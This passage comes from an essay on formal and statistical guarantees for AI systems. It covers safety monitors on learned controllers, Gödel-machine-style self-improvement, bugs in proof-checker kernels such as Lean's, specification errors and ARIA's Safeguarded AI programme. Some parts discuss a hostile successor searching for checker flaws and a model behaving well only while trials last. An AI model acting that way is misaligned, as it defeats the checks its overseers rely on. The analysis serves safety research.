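The 30-point gain on SWE-bench is a rough estimate of what a machine would lose if it had to prove that every change was beneficial, but a poor estimate of what it would lose if it had to prove that every change was safe. Zhang and colleagues ran every agent under strict time limits in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limited its effects on the host computer. If the specification said only that a change must leave the sandbox intact, one proof about the sandbox might cover all 80 changes. Zhang and colleagues warn that changes chosen for benchmark scores could introduce vulnerabilities that the benchmark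 doesn't measure. They suggest exploring designs in which a part of the system that the agent can't modify is able to halt the rest.

Later systems have kept testing and made more of the machine editable. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent rewrite the procedure that proposes improvements, which the Darwin Gödel Machine left fixed. The new system made similar progress on Polyglot, rising from 8.4% to 26.7%. It also improved at other tasks, where the original system had a median score of zero unless people adapted it by hand. Its accuracy in predicting whether conferences would accept research papers rose from 0 to 71%, although it started at 0 only because the first agent gave its answers in the wrong format. Its score for designing rewards to train a simulated robot rose from 0.060 to 0.372, slightly above the 0.348 of a standard reward. In the main experiments,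 the agent could not change the tests or the rule for choosing parents.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how productive its whole line of descendants is. This is closer to Schmidhuber's comparison of long-term futures, but it uses an estimate instead of a proof.

### Monitors on learned controllers

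Engineers have more direct evidence about refusals from machines that learn to drive or balance while a verified monitor checks their actions. They first prove that a model of the machine stays safe as long as the controller picks only permitted actions. A tool called ModelPlex then turns the model into arithmetic tests that a computer can run many times a second. One test checks whether the proposed action is permitted in the current state, and another checks whether the machine has been moving as the model's equations predict. Each action needs only a quick calculation because the engineers did the difficult proving in advance.

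Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, tried this with a simulated car that learned by trial and error to follow another car. After 100,000 training steps, they started the car from each of 12,848 situations in which a crash was avoidable:

| Result | With monitor | Without monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed | 0 | 10,492 |
| Fell too far behind | 12,375 | 2,284 |
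| Followed steadily | 473 | 72 |

The monitor prevented every crash, and with it the car followed steadily from more than six times as many starting points as without it. So the refusals didn't reduce overall performance. But the monitored car still lost the car ahead from 96% of the starting points. The monitor had turned most of the crashes into this harmless failure, and a simple learning method had found few good ways to drive within the permitted actions.

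When the second test shows that the model no longer fits, Fulton and Platzer's system lets the learner choose any action, not just a permitted one. They reason that the proof is no longer relevant at that point. With random disturbances to the car's position 5% of the time, the car crashed from only 5 starting points. This approach allows actions that a strict rule would refuse for missing facts, but it gives up the guarantee in unfamiliar situations.

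*An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) measured how often a monitor steps in. For each of 15 control problems, the experimenters trained a neural network, wrote a simpler program that imitated it, and proved that the program was safe. The network then controlled the machine, and the program took over whenever the network's next move would take the machine outside the region the proof covered. The experimenters did 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps for each problem.

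In seven of the problems, the monitor never intervened. In a pendulum problem, the network failed 60 times on its own, and the monitor prevented all such failures with 65 interventions. The worst case was an oscillator with 18 variables, where the monitor intervened 93,703 times. About 74% of these interventions prevented an unsafe move. The other 24,000 or so were unnecessary, but they affected only about 0.5% of the five million steps.

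The verified program alone was much slower than the monitored network. In a problem about balancing a pole on a cart, the program took 1,913 steps on average to reach a stable state, against 681 for the monitored network. In a driving problem, it took 514 steps against 146. This supports checking an untrusted controller's proposals over using only fully verified controllers.

More detailed proofs can reduce unnecessary refusals, but they take longer to apply. Describing the safe region with more complicated formulas cut interventions in a pendulum test by about a quarter, with little extra computation. In a driving test it cut them by only 4%, while the monitor's overhead rose from 7% to 27% of running time.

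Mismatches between a proof's model and the world can be a more common problem than bad proposals. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2019) tested a monitor on a realistic simulated car with several automatic controllers. The monitor rejected between 0.1% and 4.7% of the controllers' choices. The car's movement failed to match the model between about 4% and 66% of the time, and on every course this happened more often than a bad choice. The car then braked, although the proof no longer fully guaranteed its safety. No safety violations occurred in the tests. Driving faster made mismatches more frequent. On one course, they occurred 8% of the time with a controller that averaged 6.3 metres a second and 14% of the time with one that averaged 12.6.

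A learning system may also change its behaviour to avoid refusals. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a move passes only if the machine could follow it with an emergency manoeuvre that avoids every place an obstacle might reach. If the obstacle goes elsewhere, the refusal was unnecessary. A common way to reduce refusals is to penalise the learner for each one. In one test, a penalty of 0.01 made no difference, while a penalty of 0.1 taught the agent to put avoiding refusals above everything else, so its performance collapsed even as refusals fell.

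### Adopting stronger axioms

Designers can fix the Goodstein refusal by replacing PA with ZFC, which proves that all the sequences end. Adding the stronger version of PA's soundness schema also works, as it did for the hydra game, because PA proves that every sequence has a proof in PA that it ends.

Someone outside the system has to decide whether to trust the new axioms. This is easy for ZFC, since most mathematicians already rely on it. The decision gets harder with each further addition, and a mistake would be serious, because every action can be proved acceptable in an inconsistent theory. The designers would risk making all the proofs unreliable in order to permit a few unusual actions.

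Designers also need axioms about the world, such as an upper limit on a car's stopping distance on wet roads, because new mathematical axioms don't cover physical facts. A very high limit makes the axiom safer, but the higher the limit, the more good actions the checker refuses. Measurements can justify a lower limit.

Fixing a refusal caused by a slow proof search sometimes requires no new axioms. If the opportunity lasts, the system can run its fallback now and accept the action once the successor finds a proof.

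### Statistical certificates

Designers can also accept a small, controlled risk of error. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof that a change is an improvement with a statistical test. The system compares the changed program with the current one on fresh examples and adopts the change only if the evidence is strong enough.

A system that tests enough useless changes will eventually adopt one by luck. Wu and colleagues therefore limit the total risk to, say, 5% and divide it among all future attempts. The kth attempt might get 5% divided by k(k + 1), so the first gets 2.5%, the second about 0.83% and the third about 0.42%. These shares never add up to more than 5%, however many attempts there are. If each test's chance of wrongly approving a change stays within its share, given everything that happened earlier, the chance that the system ever adopts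 a change that isn't an improvement is at most 5%. The tests don't have to be independent, because the chance of at least one error is never greater than the sum of the chances of each error.

In one experiment, a program had to choose settings for a set of numerical calculations. When it adopted any change that did better in eight quick comparisons, 76.5% of 2,000 runs included at least one bad change. When it required the statistical certificate, none did. The final success rate was also slightly higher with the certificate (77.7% against 75.8%), but the certificate needed about 8.9 times as many comparisons. A system that refused every change stayed at 47.2%, about 30 percentage points lower than with the certificate. A simpler rule that tested each change at the 5% level, without dividing the risk among them, did just as well as the certificate with slightly less work.

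Requiring a statistical certificate can also block good changes. Later attempts have smaller risk allowances, so they need stronger evidence. In another of Wu and colleagues' tests, a modest real improvement had a 29% chance of acceptance at the 5% level, but less than a 5% chance with the allowance for a tenth attempt. Wu and colleagues also have to keep the tests and the record of used-up risk out of the successor's reach, and a certificate under the old tests can't authorise new tests, so they still need a permanent part much like a proof checker.

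The guarantee concerns average performance and doesn't limit rare disasters. With the register payoffs, acting is worthwhile if it goes wrong less than about 2% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that acting is worthwhile takes about 150 trials without a failure, or about 150,000 if a failure loses a million points. The trials must also resemble real use, and a hostile successor that can recognise a trial may behave well until the trials are over.

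Designers can require a proof that an action won't cause harm but accept test results as evidence of its benefit. A successor that proposed a faster program for filling the tank would have to prove that the program never lets the tank overflow, but would only have to show in trials that it saved time. The Darwin Gödel Machine's coding agents could work under the same arrangement if somebody proved that their sandbox was secure. The checker would then refuse a new tool only if it lacked a proof of safety.

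## What a valid proof does not establish

The designers lose the benefit of a good action when the checker refuses it, but they can lose much more when it accepts a bad one. An accepted proof is supposed to show that φ follows from T's axioms. Someone who concludes from it that a real tank won't overflow also has to trust that the checker works, that the axioms are true and that φ describes the tank correctly.

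### Trusting the axioms

A consistent theory can still be unfit for a checker. One example is PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent, the theory that led Payor's program N to accept Q. Suppose a checker used this theory, and a successor submitted a program that closes a valve, searches all texts for a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, and reopens the valve when it finds one. The specification is that the valve eventually reopens. The proof is short because one of the axioms implies that the search will succeed. The checker accepts the proof, but if PA is consistent, the search never ends and the valve stays shut.

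A consistent theory that includes PA can't make this mistake about a deadline, because PA can settle such questions by calculation, so a wrong proof would make the theory contradict itself. As in the chocolate problem, consistency is also enough for claims that a computable test never fails. Artemov proves a related result, that a consistent theory never wrongly proves that a given text is a proof of a given sentence. So designers who specify only deadlines and prohibitions of this kind need only believe that T is consistent.

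If a theory T such as Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent, no proof in T can establish that it is. Such a proof would give little reason to trust T anyway, because an inconsistent theory also proves its own consistency. Mathematicians trust PA mainly because its axioms seem obviously true of the whole numbers. Gerhard Gentzen proved PA consistent in 1936, but he used a form of induction that goes beyond PA, so his proof may not convince anyone who already doubts induction.

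The grounds for trusting ZFC are less direct. Its axioms fit a picture in which sets form in stages, with each set containing only things from earlier stages. Mathematicians have also worked in it for about a century without finding a contradiction. That record matters because Gottlob Frege's earlier system also seemed natural until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it.

Artemov assumes that nobody should be more confident in a verified fact than in the system that verified it. The same limit applies to people who don't use a checker. An engineer who calculates on paper whether a tank will overflow relies on much the same arithmetic, also without a proof that it is consistent.

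### Small kernels

Proof assistants such as Isabelle, Coq and Lean contain large programs that help people find proofs. Mistakes in those programs do no harm as long as a much smaller program, the kernel, catches them. The mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, who started the Automath project in the 1960s, had the computer write out complete proofs that a simple, separate program could check.

Robin Milner's LCF system of the 1970s worked without storing proofs. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, explains that Milner designed the programming language ML to make this possible. In ML, "theorem" can be a protected data type whose values only the kernel's inference rules can create. The rest of the program can therefore get new theorems only by using those rules.

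A kernel's size depends largely on how much its theory builds in. HOL Light, a proof assistant in the LCF tradition, has a kernel of roughly 400 lines, not much longer than Metamath's checker. The kernels of Lean and Coq run to thousands of lines, partly because they handle complicated user-defined data types directly.

Paulson thinks storing proofs wastes memory and compares it to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown. His complaint is reasonable when people write proofs on their own computers, but weaker when a hostile successor supplies the proofs. An LCF kernel relies on the programming language to protect its theorems, and a hostile program might get around this protection. De Moura, Lean's creator, makes this argument for stored proofs in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). An attacker could alter the computer's memory directly, so the kernel has to check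 the finished proof in its own process. Per-action checking can go further and run the kernel on a machine that the successor doesn't control.

### Bugs that let false proofs through

The bug in de Moura's title came to light in July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with help from AI. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. The proof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language.

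According to de Moura, two unrelated bugs let the proof through. Lean's kernel omitted a check on one kind of definition. Nanoda made that check but omitted a different one, an error its developers had fixed shortly before Kumar's proof appeared. The kernel bug made it possible to prove any statement, according to the Lean (2026) release notes. A successor that exploited such a bug could get any action accepted. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving a report that isolated the problem.

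Further searches soon found more mistakes. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped Lean's developers search with an AI that specialised in cybersecurity, and nanoda caught every mistake this search found in the kernel. Lean also lists bugs that could have affected people who exported a proof and checked it separately, unless they also used an outside checker. Paulson, writing two days before de Moura, knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel missed. Selsam's results partly address this, because running nanoda as well would have protected people from the kernel bugs, although nobody had used them to publish a false theorem.

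Lean isn't unusual in having such bugs. Paulson says people have found them in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, and by 2020 Coq's developers had found about one critical bug a year. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes a short spike in discoveries in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding these bugs. Breitner, who helps develop Lean, says very few had been found in its kernel before then.

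A second checker helps only if it doesn't share the first one's mistakes. Lean4lean, another checker for Lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developer had copied the kernel's method for that part. Even two checkers whose mistakes are fully independent protect less against a hostile successor than against an honest one. If each wrongly accepts one faulty proof in 1,000, an honest mistake gets past both only once in a million times. But a hostile successor can search for any text that both checkers accept, and a strong enough search may find a flaw in the checkers instead of a genuine proof.

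A successor's motives can't make an invalid proof valid, but they can affect how likely the successor is to find an invalid proof that the checker accepts. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

### Checkers that come with proofs

Programmers can try to remove such flaws by proving that the checker is correct. Milawa, an early example, started with a simple checker and replaced it with more capable ones. Each checker had to accept a proof that its replacement would accept only sentences the original could prove. Jared Davis and Magnus Myreen later used another proof assistant, HOL4, to prove that Milawa accepts only true sentences. Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, has a similar proof. Both proofs cover the machine code that runs on the processor, but they assume that the processor works and that HOL4's kernel checked them correctly.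 Candle's proof also assumes a sufficiently strong set theory.

Lean gained a verified checker, con-leche, in 2026. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the AI model Claude wrote both the checker and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory where they all hold. No model makes a contradiction true, so con-leche never accepts a proof of one.

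This result depends on the assumption that the set theory is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable. If Lean could prove without one that a checker for its whole theory never accepts a contradiction, it would have proved its own theory consistent. Gödel's second theorem rules that out unless the theory is inconsistent. A verified checker can therefore rule out programming mistakes in the checking algorithm, but its users still have to trust the axioms.

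Lean's official kernel, which has a history of bugs, checked con-leche's proof of correctness. This is less circular than it may seem, because con-leche would accept a false theorem only if it had a bug of its own and the official kernel had missed the resulting error in that proof. The extra protection adds little checking time. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads and executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

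The proof covers the checker as written in Lean, but a computer runs the machine code that a compiler produces from it, along with Lean's runtime system. A bug in the compiler or the runtime system could still make the checker accept a false proof. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into another language, Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. The two versions use different compilers and runtime systems, which are unlikely to share a bug, so a user who runs both has good protection against such bugs.

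When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians used Con-leche to check it.

The older project, lean4lean, has a similar aim but stays closer to the official kernel's code. In August 2026, its correctness proof didn't yet cover the part that contained the Collatz bug, and de Moura thinks finishing it would have exposed the bug. In October, de Moura expected the work to be complete within a few months.

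### When the formal statement is wrong

*Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (2026), a discussion bumbledraven started, is about a program with two faults that its proof didn't cover. One was in the runtime system, and a better-tested runtime might have avoided it. The other let an attacker make the program unavailable, and no checker could have caught it because nobody had written a specification that ruled it out.

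A specification can also be subtly wrong. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately misstated the Goldbach conjecture, which claims that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtracting a larger whole number from a smaller one gives 0. The misstated version used such a subtraction where the conjecture requires an exact sum, so 3 and 3 counted as a pair of primes adding up to 20, or to any other even number from 6 upwards. Six checkers correctly accepted the proof, because the misstated version is true.

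Measurements of how often this happens by accident are few and small. In Xena's count of OpenAI's October manuscripts, the code missed the paper's main theorem about 13% of the time. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes an audit of 26 Lean files on its own website. The audit asked four questions, taken from the Xena post:

- Does the code state what the page claims?
- Does it compile?
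- Does it use only the axioms that the page lists?
- Does a second checker accept it?

Six checkers accepted all 26 files, but thirteen statements on the site went beyond what the files proved. Under the newest version of Lean, two files no longer compiled, and eight theorems depended on an axiom that wasn't listed on the site. These problems have since been corrected.

Neither figure reliably estimates how often AI gets a statement wrong, because some of OpenAI's code may have been unfinished and the website audited its own small sample. But both figures show that agreement among checkers is no evidence about a statement's meaning, since every checker checks the same formal sentence.

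*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines the argument as well as the statement. It shows that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations doesn't correspond to the written proof that came with it. An AI that has to produce code Lean will accept may repair or replace a step in the written argument, so the written argument may be wrong even if Lean accepts the code. This matters much less to a parent, which needs only a valid proof of φ, than to mathematicians who want to learn from the written proof.

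Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than determining whether programs halt. So no algorithm can translate every text faithfully. Like Rice's theorem, this result does not settle how well people or AI systems can translate the particular texts that matter.

Per-action checking requires less translation because the designers write only one specification. They can study one sentence far more carefully than anyone could study hundreds. They can also try it on simple cases, and trying 20 would have exposed the false version of Goldbach's conjecture. But an error in the specification affects every action the system checks. The risk is higher if an AI translates the rules, as in Rashie's system for banks, because perhaps nobody has read the formal version closely.

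### Proofs about the physical world

Even a specification that its readers understand perfectly may refer to a model that doesn't match the world. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that this will prevent strong guarantees against most serious AI threats in the near term. Dickson is responding to Tegmark and Omohundro and to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024), which proposes building a mathematical model of an AI's surroundings, writing a safety specification in terms of that model, and requiring a proof that the AI meets the specification.

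One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to make sure that bugs in the lander's software wouldn't make it fail. They had no proof that it would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about four-fifths of the risk.

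Biological harm is harder still to model. Dickson argues that the only way to predict precisely what a new virus would do to people is to simulate it inside a complete human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Measuring the body to be simulated would be another problem. Researchers at Google needed 1.4 petabytes to record the structure of about a millionth of a human brain.

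Social harms are also hard to define. Whether a chatbot's answer misleads people depends on who reads it and where they repeat it. A specification that forbade only false statements would still allow a genuine photograph presented out of context, which can also mislead people.

A commenter on the post objects that these examples are much more ambitious than the actual proposals, since proving that a DNA synthesiser can't produce certain known pathogens doesn't require simulating a human body. That seems right, because the specification can list sequences instead of defining illness. However, it would allow a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list. Designers can often replace a harm they can't define with a narrower condition they can, but the proof then covers only that condition.

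Dickson also asks how anyone would know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. It might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door, and the user of an online chatbot can't inspect the hardware. A guarantee about a physical machine would therefore need continual inspections. This problem also affects the checkers that Tegmark and Omohundro want to build into equipment, since somebody has to make sure the checker is still there.

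Dickson expected AI to help substantially with finding proofs, but not with modelling or specification until it became superintelligent. The costs of AI-written proofs in 2026 support the prediction about proofs. The prediction about modelling is harder to judge, because flaws in a model of the world are harder to measure than the time or expense of a proof search.

### Models with stated uncertainty

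Dickson assumes that supporters of the approach mostly want to guarantee a failure rate of zero. But one proposal Dickson discusses, for DNA synthesis, is to prove that the risk stays below a cautious limit. Such a proof can allow for some ignorance about the world if the model includes that ignorance.

Dalrymple founded the Safeguarded AI programme to develop these ideas, and it is trying to make such models practical. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, which sets out the programme's current aims, the models should handle two kinds of uncertainty. Engineers could enter the exact probability that a valve jams, or a range such as 0.1% to 0.5% a year if that is all they know. The proof then has to hold for every value in the range. A specification might limit how much the system can raise the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing, much as Fallenstein and Soares compare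 each action with a fallback.

One way to prove a limit on risk is to give every state of the modelled system a score:

1. No score is negative, and every unsafe state has a score of at least 1.
2. From any safe state, the average score after the next step is no higher than the current score.
3. The system starts with a score of 0.01.

The chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most 1%, because a higher chance would push the average score above 0.01. Mathematicians call such a score a supermartingale. Finding one for a complicated machine may be extremely hard, but Ammann hopes that AI systems can learn suitable scores and that a small trusted checker can verify them.

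The proof guarantees the limit only if the probabilities in the model are accurate. Suppose a proof assumes that the valve jams in at most 0.5% of years, but corrosion has raised the true figure to 5%. The proof is still valid, but the tank may overflow ten times as often as the limit allows. Ammann therefore wants systems to keep comparing their observations with the model, as the monitored cars did, so that people can notice when an assumption fails.

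This answers part of Dickson's criticism. Engineers don't need a perfect model of a valve, because a wide enough range can cover what they don't know. A range helps less with a new virus or a misleading photograph, because nobody knows how wide it would need to be, and one that included every possibility might make the limit useless. Ammann also treats as an open problem how an outsider could know that a proof concerns the system actually in use.

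### The programme in 2026

Safeguarded AI has £59 million from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. It began in 2024 and should finish at the end of 2027. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be used only behind a "gatekeeper" that enforced those guarantees. According to Ammann, timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient.

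ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has dropped its plan to spend £18 million on developing its own AI models. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have most of the abilities the programme needed. The money went instead to tools for writing and checking formal models. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists active teams working on probabilistic models and certificates, and several theory projects that have closed.

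The first applications are in cybersecurity. Dalrymple suggested starting with a verified firewall, which could protect power grids and water systems that now send their data over the internet. Ammann points to an American programme in which verified software, such as seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter that could carry a crew. Energy networks, transport and medical devices are supposed to follow as the tools improve.

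The choice of cybersecurity fits Dickson's view that formal verification works best on software. Dalrymple's reasons for the choice were that AI might change society sooner than expected and that results come faster in information technology, so it doesn't show that the more ambitious modelling failed. But the programme will need results from physical systems to answer Dickson's main objection.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs. Funding is £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, according to IUK Business Connect's *ARIA*. Each team must state its assumptions and the kinds of attack its proof covers. A separate group will then attack the finished software, which could reveal a missing requirement or a false assumption that the proof checker could not detect.
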